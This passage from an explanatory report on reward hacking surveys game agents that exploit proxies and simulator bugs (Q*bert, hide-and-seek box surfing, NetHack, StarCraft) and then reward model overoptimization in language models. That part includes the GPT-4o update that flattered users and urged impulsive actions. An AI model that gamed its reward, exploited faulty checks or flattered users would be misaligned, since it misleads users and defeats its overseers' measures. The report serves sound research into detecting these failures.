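Neither adjustment stops a team that is far ahead from putting off its win to collect more gold. The game's design probably prevented much of the remaining exploitation. A destroyed barracks stays destroyed, so a team can't earn the reward for it repeatedly. Gold and experience make a team stronger, so collecting them usually helps it win, and a team that collects them idly will lose to an opponent that attacks. CoastRunners had none of these protections. Its targets reappeared, hitting them brought the boat no closer to the finish, and the other boats couldn't punish it for circling.

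DeepMind's StarCraft work treated the proxy and the goal as separate rewards from the start. *StarCraft II* (2017) introduced the research environment that AlphaStar later used, which offers two rewards. One is +1, 0 or −1 for a win, tie or loss, which the paper calls "the real reward that we care about". The other is the game's built-in Blizzard score, which rises as a player mines resources and falls when the player loses units or buildings. The score gives feedback far more often, but it correlates only partly with winning, and a player could raise it by mining and avoiding battle.

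AlphaStar's developers gave agents pseudo-rewards, in addition to the match result, for following a build order (the sequence in which a player constructs buildings and units) from a human game. These could conflict with winning if the human's plan was poor. But an exact copy of the build order earned the maximum pseudo-reward, so an agent couldn't keep gaining reward by repeating itself the way the boat did.

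### When a reward counts as hackable

These cases suggest that some proxies are much worse than others. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, offer a formal test. Write $J(\pi)$ for the average true return of a policy $\pi$ and $\tilde J(\pi)$ for its average proxy return. The proxy is hackable over a set of policies if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

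$$\tilde J(\pi') > \tilde J(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi') < J(\pi)$$

A proxy is hackable if switching from some policy $\pi$ to another policy $\pi'$ raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable. For the boat, finishing the race ($\pi$) and looping ($\pi'$) are one such pair.

Skalse and colleagues prove that very few proxies are unhackable. Over the set of all stochastic policies, meaning policies that may choose their actions at random, a proxy can be unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. A policy's return is a weighted sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often the policy takes that action in that state. Changing how often different outcomes occur can therefore nearly always produce a trade that the two rewards value differently.

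Even AlphaZero's reward can stop matching the goal if the goal changes slightly. AlphaZero receives +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, while some chess tournaments award 3, 1 and 0 points. Both scales put a win above a draw and a draw above a loss. But a strategy that wins 45% of games and loses the rest averages −0.1 on AlphaZero's scale and 1.35 tournament points, while one that always draws averages 0 on AlphaZero's scale and 1 tournament point. An agent that switches from the first strategy to the second therefore raises its training reward but lowers its tournament score.

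It would be odd to put this mismatch in the same category as the burning boat. Under the definition, a proxy is hackable if switching between any two policies in the set would raise the proxy reward but lower the true reward, whether or not training would lead to that switch. Skalse and colleagues show that useful unhackable proxies exist for finite sets of policies, but a neural network in training isn't limited to a short list of policies.

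*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition that fits the examples better. It starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human behaviour, and requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under that policy. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it does worse on the true reward than the base policy did. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) writes this as

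$$J(\pi^*_{\text{proxy}}) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\pi^*_{\text{proxy}}$ is the policy that maximizes the proxy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the base policy. In the traffic example in *Correlated Proxies*, cars with a high average speed usually have short commutes, but a policy trained to maximize average speed ended up with a lower true reward than typical human drivers.

If ordinary human play is the base policy for both games, the CoastRunners score is hackable, because most people try to finish the race and the agent scored higher without finishing. AlphaZero's reward is not hackable by this standard, because a chess program that maximizes it would still collect more tournament points than any human.

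### What the board games escape

Someone who holds that game wins are true rewards can reply that this argument does not apply to chess or Go. AlphaZero received no reward for capturing a queen, so it had no intermediate points to farm. Repeating a position in chess leads to a draw, which was worth 0. The reply is correct for a designer who wants wins. The failures in the other games also support the theory behind the reply, which predicts that an agent will neglect whatever its reward leaves out.

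But the reply makes the claim much narrower, limiting it to games in which the designer wants only the win and the agent can learn from wins alone. The second condition excludes many games. *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes learning from wins and losses as "prohibitively hard" in most of the StarCraft battles. Dharna and colleagues make the same point about NetHack, where ascension is easy to detect but so rare that rewarding it alone teaches an agent nothing. Chess and Go avoid the problem through self-play. When two beginners play each other, one of them usually wins, so even a random policy gets useful feedback.

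The designers of the NetHack and StarCraft agents were therefore in a similar position to someone training a chat model, because they couldn't train on what they wanted and used a proxy instead. However, they could still measure what they wanted. The StarCraft researchers could plot the win rate next to the reward and see the two diverge, whereas a developer whose chat model's scores keep rising has no comparable measure to check them against.

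## Exploits of bugs in emulators and simulators

Plotting the win rate reveals agents that farm rewards instead of winning, but not agents that win by exploiting a simulator bug. Four cases suggest that simulator bugs can lead to reward hacking even when the objective is correct, although a faulty objective could still explain three of them.

### A glitch worth a million points in Q\*bert

In Q\*bert, an arcade game from the early 1980s, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes and completes a level by changing the colour of every cube. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained networks to play it and seven other Atari games. They used an evolution strategy, a method from the 1970s based on mutation and selection, and their reward was the game's score without DQN's clipping.

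In each round, the algorithm makes 798 copies of the current policy network, adds random noise to the 1.7 million parameters of each copy, and has every copy play one episode. It ranks the copies by score and averages the parameters of the best 50. The copy in place $i$ gets the weight

$$w_i = \frac{\ln 50.5 - \ln i}{\sum_{j=1}^{50} (\ln 50.5 - \ln j)}$$

which gives the top copy about 8% of the total. An unlimited score normally makes a flaw more attractive to training, but ranking removes that effect, because the top copy gets its 8% whether it scored 20,000 points or a million. The algorithm found the bug anyway.

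The policy completes the first level and then hops from cube to cube in what looks like a random pattern. The game does not advance to the next level, the cubes start to blink, and the score climbs to nearly a million before the episode reaches its time limit. Chrabaszcz and colleagues discovered this by watching the agent play. They didn't know why it happened and report no fix.

They trained three policies with their own algorithm and three with a newer evolution strategy from OpenAI, then had each policy play 30 evaluation games. These are the average scores after the longer of their two training times:

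| Training run | Older evolution strategy | OpenAI's evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 263,242 | 12,775 |
| Middle | 16,673 | 5,075 |
| Worst | 5,137 | 4,300 |

The bug-exploiting policy averaged 263,242 points over 30 games that differed only in how long the agent had to wait before its first move. It probably never scored close to that average in a single game. Chrabaszcz and colleagues report that it got a low score in 22 of the 30 games. Eight games of about 980,000 points and 22 of about 2,000 would produce almost exactly the published average and spread. The policy's average is 20 times that of OpenAI's best run, even though the policy probably scored lower than that run in most games.

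Another Q\*bert policy exploits a weakness in the scoring, like the CoastRunners lagoon, rather than a malfunction like the blinking cubes. The agent lures an enemy to the edge and jumps off, and the enemy follows. The agent loses a life, but the points for the kill are enough to earn an extra one, and it repeats the sequence.

Q\*bert is weak evidence that a correct objective isn't enough. Chrabaszcz and colleagues compared algorithms by score, and they list the discovery of the bug among their contributions. For anyone who wanted skilled play, the score was a reasonable proxy until the glitch let the agent gain points without skill.

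### Hide-and-seek in a flawed physics engine

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) used self-play with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to train two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek with a simple reward. One to three hiders and one to three seekers share an arena with boxes and ramps that they can move or lock in place. The physics engine MuJoCo computes the forces and collisions. A game lasts 240 steps, and for the first 96 the seekers can't move and neither team receives a reward. At each step after that, the hiders receive +1 if all of them are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers receive the opposite.

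The earliest version of the hide-and-seek game had no boundary. According to Dharna and colleagues, the hiders used their head start to grab an object as a screen and run away from the seekers forever. The researchers enclosed the arena with walls and added a penalty of −10 for straying too far outside it.

For a long time, training went as Baker and colleagues had hoped. The hiders learned to build forts out of boxes after about 25 million games. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to climb over the walls with ramps, and after 10 million more, the hiders learned to lock the ramps away at the edge of the arena. Baker and colleagues expected no further strategies, but after 380 million games in total, the seekers had learned to drag a box to a locked ramp, climb from it onto the box and ride the box to the hiders' fort.

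Box surfing works because an agent's move action applies a force to its body even when it isn't touching the ground. If the agent is holding the box it stands on, the box moves too, which wouldn't happen with a real person on a crate. The hiders countered by locking every box before the seekers could move, although teams of one or two often ran out of time. The hiders also found a bug in the engine that made a ramp slip through the wall when they pushed it into a corner at the right angle, so the seekers could no longer use it.

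The reward did little to help the researchers spot these exploits, because a flat reward in self-play can mean that both teams are improving or that neither is. Baker and colleagues therefore tracked how far the boxes and ramps moved, but box surfing appeared only as a slight increase in box movement, so they had to watch the games to see what was happening.

As one would expect, the presence of an opponent limited how long the surfing trick was useful, and no programmer had to intervene. But competition also rewarded finding bugs. Pushing a ramp out of the arena, for example, is useful only against seekers who have learned to climb ramps. Self-play stopped one side from benefiting indefinitely from its exploit, but it did not restore the game the designers intended.

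It is unclear whether the designers minded box surfing. Baker and colleagues count it as one of the six stages of emergent strategy that are their main result, but their discussion lists it among the unwanted behaviours that future environments should avoid. They wanted agents to win with tactics that would make sense in a physical world, but they rewarded only winning.

### The NetHack agent that hallucinated its goal

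A standard task in the NetHack research environment gives the agent a reward of 50 for finding the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down in the dungeon. An untrained agent almost never gets there, so it learns nothing from this reward alone. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, added a second reward. They had Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter language model, compare pairs of NetHack's short on-screen messages, such as "You find a hidden door" and "It's solid stone", and choose the one that suggested more progress. They fitted a reward model to these choices using the same formula as RLHF, then trained the agent with PPO on both rewards together.

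The agent succeeded in about 30% of games according to the 2023 paper, or 40% according to Dharna and colleagues. No earlier method had made real progress on the task without copying human play. But Klissarov and colleagues found that the agent almost never left the first level.

In NetHack, the agent survived for thousands of turns until it found a yellow mold, a monster whose flesh causes hallucinations, which it killed and ate. Hallucinating characters see the appearance of monsters change, so the agent walked up to another monster and did not attack it, even if the monster attacked first. With luck, the monster eventually looked like the Oracle. The environment then recorded a success, because it checked only whether something that looked like the Oracle was next to the agent.

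Klissarov and colleagues fixed the check by requiring that the character not be hallucinating. An agent trained on the repaired task still found the real Oracle, though less often. In another experiment, they left the faulty check in place and reworded the instructions to Llama 2, keeping nearly the same meaning. The resulting agent went down into the dungeon and looked for the Oracle as intended. Whether an agent finds a bug during training can depend on details that have no obvious connection to the bug.

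The agent trained only on the 50-point reward never discovered the trick. The learned reward encouraged the agent to fight, explore and stay alive, and these skills let it reach the yellow mold. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", because neither reward produced the behaviour on its own. The flaw was in a few lines of hand-written code, and the reward model only made the agent skilled enough to exploit it.

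### A StarCraft battle won by the built-in AI

The view that reward hacking comes from bad rewards can still explain these three cases. The Q\*bert score went up without good play, the hide-and-seek reward did not depend on physical plausibility, and the NetHack check could be passed with something that only looked like the Oracle. The StarCraft case is harder to explain this way.

The StarCraft benchmark of Samvelyan and colleagues uses a shaped reward by default, but also offers a plain one of +1 for winning a battle and −1 for losing it. Jakob Foerster, one of the benchmark's developers, described the first experiments without shaping to Dharna and colleagues. The reward was rising, and the team thought that its agents were learning to fight. When the researchers watched some battles, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area in which the benchmark's software could control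 their units. StarCraft II's built-in AI then took over and fought the battle for them.

Foerster doesn't say which learning algorithm the team used. In an even battle, the built-in AI would presumably have been fighting itself, so the agents' side would have won about half the time. For agents that had been losing every battle, that would raise the average reward from −1 to about 0, even if they had learned nothing about combat. The team fixed the problem by changing what happened at the boundary so that the built-in AI no longer took over.

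The published benchmark closes a similar loophole. An idle StarCraft unit normally shoots back when attacked, so an agent that gave no orders would still do some fighting. Samvelyan and colleagues replaced the agents' units with copies with these automatic responses turned off.

This case matters more than the others because the reward had the same form as AlphaZero's. It had a maximum of +1 and no intermediate points to farm, and the game engine computed it correctly, since the enemy units were in fact dead. Potential-based shaping would not have helped, because there was no shaping to correct, and a plot of the win rate would only have confirmed the apparent progress.

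Whether a reward is true depends on the environment as well as the scoring rule. Arguably, the designers wanted the trained agents to do the fighting as well as win, and the reward left that out. While the agents could hand over control, a win could come from the wrong player, so +1 for a win was a proxy. After the fix, the agents could no longer win that way, and the same +1 became a true reward again. Dharna and colleagues note that they would have classed the case as a flaw in the reward if the team had penalized the agents for leaving instead of changing the boundary.

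*Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* notes that wins and losses alone are rarely enough to learn these battles, so the exploit may have been easier to learn than the task. Suppose, with invented numbers, that random play wins one battle in 10,000 by fighting and one in 50 by wandering over the boundary. The first 10,000 battles would contain about 200 wins from leaving the area and one from combat, and the algorithm would reinforce the actions that preceded the wins. Shaped rewards can teach an agent the wrong behavior, as they did with the regenerating shields, but removing them left these agents with a reward signal that came mostly from the bug.

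The evidence is a researcher's recollection, with no win rates or learning curves, so it can't show how strong the effect was. But it is enough to show that a reward for winning can lead to reward hacking even when it is computed correctly.

### Curiosities or false assumptions

Real physics has no bugs, so tricks that a policy learns from bugs in a simulator stop working outside it. A robot in a warehouse can't surf on boxes, for example. A developer who moves the policy out of the simulator will soon notice the failure.

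Krakovna and colleagues argue that the underlying problem is "a failure of abstraction". They describe a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Its designer had made a false assumption about the simulated physics. They also imagine a system that optimizes road traffic, whose designers assume that the routing infrastructure has no software bugs or security holes, but a capable enough agent might find one. Designers rarely write down such assumptions because the details never occurred to them, and more complex tasks have more of these details.

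Dharna and colleagues retell a 2002 experiment that used physical circuits instead of a simulator. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to configure electronic components into an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave, in this case at 25,000 cycles per second. They left out the capacitors that normally set the frequency. One circuit earned a nearly perfect score without being an oscillator. It used the circuit board's tracks as an antenna and amplified radio waves from computers in the laboratory.

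Bird and Layzell had assumed that any signal would come from the circuit, but the algorithm found a source outside it. Their loose scoring also gave credit for strong output even if it was noise, and sampled the signal for only two milliseconds, enough for 50 cycles. The radio therefore supports the claim that false assumptions matter outside simulators, but it doesn't show a correct objective failing in the real world.

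The kind of bug that some of the game agents found is a better reason to take Krakovna and colleagues seriously. Box surfing depends on bad physics and wouldn't work in a real room. But the StarCraft agents exploited a fallback that handed control from one program to another, and the NetHack agent exploited a check that tested how something looked instead of what it was. Neither fault involves simulated physics, so more accurate physics wouldn't prevent them. Banks, hospitals and traffic systems also run on software with fallbacks and checks, and developers who train an agent to act through such software could make the same mistakes.

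### How common such exploits are

Collections of exploits don't show whether exploits are rare or common, because their compilers didn't count the training runs in which nothing strange happened. Krakovna and colleagues had gathered about 60 examples by 2020, and Dharna and colleagues present 26. Dharna and colleagues say that their anecdotes show unexpected behaviour to be commonplace, but 26 hand-picked cases can't establish that. The cases do show that the published record is incomplete, because 16 of them are newly documented accounts from the researchers involved.

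Individual papers give only partial counts of how often agents exploit such bugs. Chrabaszcz and colleagues report a bug in one of their eight Atari games. Judging by the scores, one of their three Q\*bert runs found it, and that policy triggered it in eight of 30 games. Klissarov and colleagues tested their agents on five NetHack tasks and describe an exploit of this kind in one. These fractions probably overstate the general rate, since this report includes both papers because they contain exploits. The samples are also tiny. OpenAI's evolution strategy missed the Q\*bert bug in all three of its runs, but if each run had a one in three chance of finding it, all three would miss it about 30% of the time.

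Whether researchers see an exploit also depends on how long they train the agents. In Baker and colleagues' standard setup, agents needed 132 million games to reach the stage where hiders lock the ramps away. Researchers who stopped training there would not have seen box surfing, and would have had good reason to think that the agents would find no more unexpected strategies.

Anyone who looks only at reward curves will also miss most exploits. In each of the four cases, researchers recognized the exploit by looking at what the agents did, and in the StarCraft case the rising reward had looked like success.

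To measure how often exploits occur, researchers would have to choose a set of environments in advance, train several algorithms on each for a long time, and have people watch the resulting policies without knowing which ones to suspect. None of these projects attempted that, so the claim that exploits are rare is unproven. Even a low rate per environment would not be very reassuring, because reinforcement learning trains an agent to repeat an exploit that it first found by a rare accident.

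### Why Go and chess offer few bugs

None of the exploits these authors describe comes from Go or chess. None of the authors explains why board games are so much less prone to such exploits, but the likely reasons are easy to see.

A physics engine approximates physical behavior, and its bugs are the places where the approximation fails. The rules of chess, by contrast, define the game completely, so programmers can test a chess program against them. From the starting position there are 20 possible first moves, 400 sequences of two moves, 8,902 of three and 197,281 of four, and a program that gets a different number has a bug. Programmers have no comparable list of correct answers for how a ramp should behave when someone shoves it into a corner.

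The closed set of legal moves also helps. No other program takes over if the agent strays from normal play, and the agent can't edit the board, whereas a language model with access to the computer running the game may be able to do so. Human players have also spent centuries looking for loopholes, and rule-makers have closed them. Chess has draws by repetition and a fifty-move rule partly because a losing player could otherwise shuffle pieces forever, much as the hiders ran away forever in an arena without walls.

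The explanation is partly a matter of definition. AlphaGo's designers had no objection to a bizarre way of winning, but Baker and colleagues wanted plausible tactics, so a bizarre one could count as an exploit in their game.

The environment in ordinary RLHF is at least as hard to exploit as a chessboard, because it has no physics to distort and no boundary to cross. The reward model is therefore the main thing left to exploit.

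## What happens when a language model is optimized against a learned reward model

Karpathy gave no figures for his claim that chat models drift into answers their reward models overrate, but Gao, Schulman and Hilton, then at OpenAI, had published some almost two years earlier. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), they measured how far a policy can raise a reward model's score before its answers start to get worse.

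### A network in place of the labelers

The direct way to draw such a curve is to have people judge the answers at every stage of training. That is expensive, because each point takes many judgements and the differences between neighbouring points are small. Gao and colleagues instead used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, which they called the gold reward model, and defined its scores as the truth.

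They then ran the usual procedure with the gold model in place of the labelers. They sampled 100,000 pairs of responses and marked the one with the higher gold score in each pair as preferred. They held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Finally, they optimized a language model against each proxy and scored its answers with the gold model.

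They optimized in two ways. One was PPO, mostly with the KL penalty switched off, because the penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold reward in their tests. Its effect on the gold reward itself was like that of stopping early. The other method was best-of-$n$ sampling, which changes no parameters. The language model writes $n$ answers to a prompt, and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. Choosing this way still shifts the distribution of answers, and the size of the shift depends only on $n$:

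$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The best of 1,000 answers is 5.9 nats from the original policy, and the best of 60,000 is 10 nats away.

### Two curves and where they peak

In every case the gold reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. Gao and colleagues found that two short formulas fit the gold reward well. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. For best-of-$n$ sampling,

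$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

and for reinforcement learning,

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here $R$ is the gain in gold reward over the initial policy, in standard deviations of the gold score. Each method and reward model has its own fitted values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. This $\beta$ is not the KL penalty coefficient.

The reinforcement learning curve peaks where its slope is zero:

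$$\alpha - \beta \ln d - \beta = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

The gold reward peaks where $\ln d^* = \alpha/\beta - 1$, and substituting this into the formula gives a peak reward of $\beta d^*$. With the illustrative values $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the peak is at $d^* = e^{1.4} \approx 4.06$, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 16.4 nats and a gold reward of 1.01.

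| KL divergence (nats) | $d$ | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.85 |
| 16.4 | 4.06 | 1.01 |
| 36 | 6 | 0.91 |
| 64 | 8 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.24 |
| 121.5 | 11.02 | 0 |
| 144 | 12 | −0.25 |

The curve is broad near its peak, so a developer who stopped anywhere between 4 and 36 nats would keep at least 84% of the best possible gain. The gain falls to zero at 121.5 nats, and beyond that the policy is worse than before reinforcement learning began. Under this formula, the gain reaches zero at $e^2$ (about 7.4) times the KL divergence of the peak, whatever the coefficients. For best-of-$n$, it reaches zero at four times the KL divergence of the peak.

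Gao and colleagues chose the formulas by trying several forms and keeping the ones that fit the data best, not by deriving them from theory. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives with a finite slope either extrapolated worse or needed another coefficient. The best-of-$n$ formula has stronger support because they chose it using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and its predictions came close to the results when they later ran the experiment up to $n = 60{,}000$.

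KL divergence is a poor way to compare best-of-$n$ and PPO, because PPO reaches the same result at a much higher KL. Best-of-$n$ only picks among answers sampled from the original policy, while PPO can also change the policy in ways unrelated to the reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and PPO reached a higher peak gold reward.

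### Bigger reward models and more comparisons

Larger proxies were harder to exploit. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ worked for proxies of every size, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the parameter count grew. A small drop in $\beta$ has a large effect because $\beta$ appears in an exponent. In the example, lowering $\beta$ from 0.25 to 0.20 moves the peak from 16 nats to 55 and raises its height from 1.01 to 1.48.

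More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's preferences barely better than chance. Training a proxy on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference to the gold reward, whereas training it on 8,000 different comparisons improved the gold reward substantially.

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for how the amount of training data affects a proxy, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The highest gold reward attainable with a proxy grew roughly as $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons.

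$\sqrt{\ln M}$ grows very slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by 40%, and doubling the data again adds less than 3%. The explanation treats training as a search for the best of a set of random draws. A proxy can only identify good answers among those it has information about, so more data enlarges the set, but the best of a larger set is only slightly better. The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is 3.9. The same theory implies a limit on how much optimization the data can support, since the useful KL divergence grows only with $\ln M$.

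The evidence for the square root is weaker than the evidence for slow growth. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation and plain $\ln M$ explained 99.0%. With noisy labels, plain $\ln M$ fit slightly better. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-$n$ and a related reweighting of sampled answers instead of training policies, and none of their labels came from people.

### When a more accurate judge trains a worse policy

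Gao and colleagues suspected that a proxy reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons might determine how well it holds up under optimization, regardless of how developers achieved that accuracy. They found weak support for this, and a more recent experiment counts against it.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studied reward models, or judges, that compare two stories and write out a verdict instead of scoring each story. Some judges gave only the verdict, and others wrote out their reasoning first. A 32-billion-parameter gold judge, trained on Reddit votes for short stories, supplied the labels. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the verdict-only judges did at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the story-writing policy trained with the verdict-only judge reached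 the higher peak gold rating.

Within a single training run of a reasoning judge, held-out accuracy rose from 79.2% after 250 steps to 82.3% after 300, but the earlier version trained the better policy. Held-out accuracy is measured on pairs of human-written stories, while a policy's stories look less and less like those as it trains.

It is unclear how much better the verdict-only judges really are. They differed from the other judges in training method as well as format, and the gold judge also gives only verdicts, so it may share their biases. When Raychev and colleagues asked another language model to compare 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy, it chose the story from the policy trained against a verdict-only judge 42 times, close to the 40 expected by chance.

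The effect of policy size is also unsettled. Gao and colleagues expected a larger policy to find a proxy's weaknesses sooner. Their 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than their 1.2-billion one and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. In Raychev and colleagues' runs with reasoning judges, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 130 and the 4-billion one at around step 320, while two smaller ones were still near their best when the runs ended at step 460. With verdict-only judges, larger policies did better. The results don't strictly conflict, because Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes and measured optimization by KL divergence rather than training steps. Still, it isn't safe to assume that a large policy is no more likely to exploit a reward model than a small one.

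### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues discuss their curves using a 2018 taxonomy by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, which divides the law into four effects.

The regressional effect comes from noise. Suppose the proxy score $\hat X$ is the gold score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed with mean 0. Then answers with a proxy score of $\hat x$ have an average gold score of

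$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat X = \hat x] = \hat x \, \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the noise varies as much as the gold score does, the gold score rises on average by only half as much as the proxy score. Answers with a proxy score of 2 have an average gold score of 1, and answers with a proxy score of 4 average 2. Noise of this kind can't make the gold reward fall, because more optimization still improves the answers.

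The extremal effect occurs when optimization pushes the policy outside the range where a rule learned from the training data holds. Suppose the answers in the comparisons run from 50 to 200 words, and the longer ones are usually better because they leave less out. The reward model may learn to score longer answers higher and apply that rule to answers of 2,000 words, which labelers never saw and users don't want.

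The causal effect can occur without extreme cases. For example, longer answers may tend to be better only because well-informed writers produce answers that are both longer and better. A policy that pads its answers then makes them longer without adding information. Gao and colleagues expect this to look much like the regressional effect in the curves, with proxy reward increasing but gold reward not.

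The adversarial effect occurs when the policy actively manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their GPT-3-family models were too weak to do this, and warned that their scaling laws might not hold for models that can.

They attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to the extremal effect, and interpret the smaller $\beta$ of larger proxies as a sign that those proxies score unfamiliar answers more accurately. This is plausible, but they reached it largely by elimination. They didn't measure how unfamiliar the answers were to each proxy, or check whether the errors began once answers fell outside the range of the proxy's training data.

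### What overoptimized text looks like

The same curve appears when people judge the outputs. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained policies to summarize Reddit posts, using one reward model and KL penalties of different strengths. Labelers then compared the results with summaries written by people. Light optimization improved the summaries, but further optimization made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

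This can also happen without a learned reward model. When Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-$n$ sampling to optimize ROUGE, a formula that counts word overlap with a reference summary, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they optimized against their reward models.

"Learning to summarize from human feedback" includes summaries from a policy about 250 nats from its starting point. One post came from a man of 28 who wanted to learn gymnastics. Its summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and continues with a complaint about long-term fitness progress. Summaries of other posts, about a broken fridge or a roommate's rent, follow the same pattern: somebody "stubbornly" does something, three question marks follow, and the text closes with swearing and a plea for help. These summaries are terrible, but each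 still gives the rough gist of its post, presumably because the reward model's score did depend on that. Karpathy's example of a repeated "the", by contrast, suggests that the policy forgets the task altogether.

Excessive length is a more common symptom, and it appears long before the text becomes incoherent. Stiennon and colleagues tested a reward model with 6.7 billion parameters on summaries that people had improved with small edits. It preferred the improved version 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% for human evaluators. But when the edits made the summary shorter, it preferred the improved version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. The average accuracy hid this bias toward longer summaries, which a policy could exploit.

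Such policies learn more than just to be wordy. After Stiennon and colleagues corrected for length, people still preferred the best policy's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time, roughly five percentage points less than before the correction.

A larger reward model seems to reduce the problem. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training a family of reasoning models, compares reward models of different sizes. The policy raised its scores largely by writing longer responses when trained with the 7-billion-parameter reward model, but response length stayed much more stable with the 72-billion-parameter one. Other biases are harder to predict. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) traces one case of overoptimization to a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

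Both the proxy and the gold measure can miss repetition across outputs. In one of Raychev and colleagues' settings, 94% of the stories from the policy's highest-rated stage had the same opening line. The judges had little chance to notice because they compared two stories for one prompt at a time, and the line is only a flaw when it recurs across many stories.

### Errors that the gold model can't catch

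The gold model that Gao and colleagues used is itself a flawed network, as one of their examples shows. They asked what is full of holes but still holds water, and published the answers that the proxy chose from increasingly large samples. From 10 answers, it chose "A sponge", which is correct and has a gold score of 0.48. From 100, it chose a tornado, which has a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000, it chose a pothole, described as "a structural vulnerability that allows water to penetrate its cavity", which has a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's.

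The laws describe averages over many prompts, and one riddle is little evidence about those. But the proxies were trained on the gold model's labels and shared its GPT-3 architecture, so the proxy and gold models may well have made some of the same mistakes. The measured fall would then be smaller than the real one, because any flaw that both models reward would be counted as quality.

The experiment's bigger omission is human error. The labels are right by definition, so only the proxy's imitation of them can be wrong, but real labelers can also prefer the wrong answer. Gao and colleagues cite a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball, without grasping it. A reward model that copied those people's judgements perfectly would still have rewarded the hand.

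Flattery exploits this second kind of error. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model tried to please users not only by complimenting them but also by validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them towards impulsive actions.

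The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

The results of OpenAI's standard evaluations before release looked good, but none of the evaluations tracked sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users' response was positive.

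This is weaker evidence of overoptimization than the laboratory curves. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory. It also called its explanation an early assessment and published no graph of reward against quality. But the case illustrates how a test can share the flaw of the reward it checks, a problem that the laboratory work leaves out. OpenAI checked a reward based partly on users' approval with a trial that also measured users' approval, whereas the StarCraft researchers could check a misleading reward against the win rate.

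### The same curve without a separate reward model

Since 2023 many developers have dropped the separate reward model and trained the policy directly on the comparisons. The best-known method is direct preference optimization, or DPO. It starts from the fact that the best possible policy under the usual RLHF objective, with its KL penalty of strength $\beta$, satisfies

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

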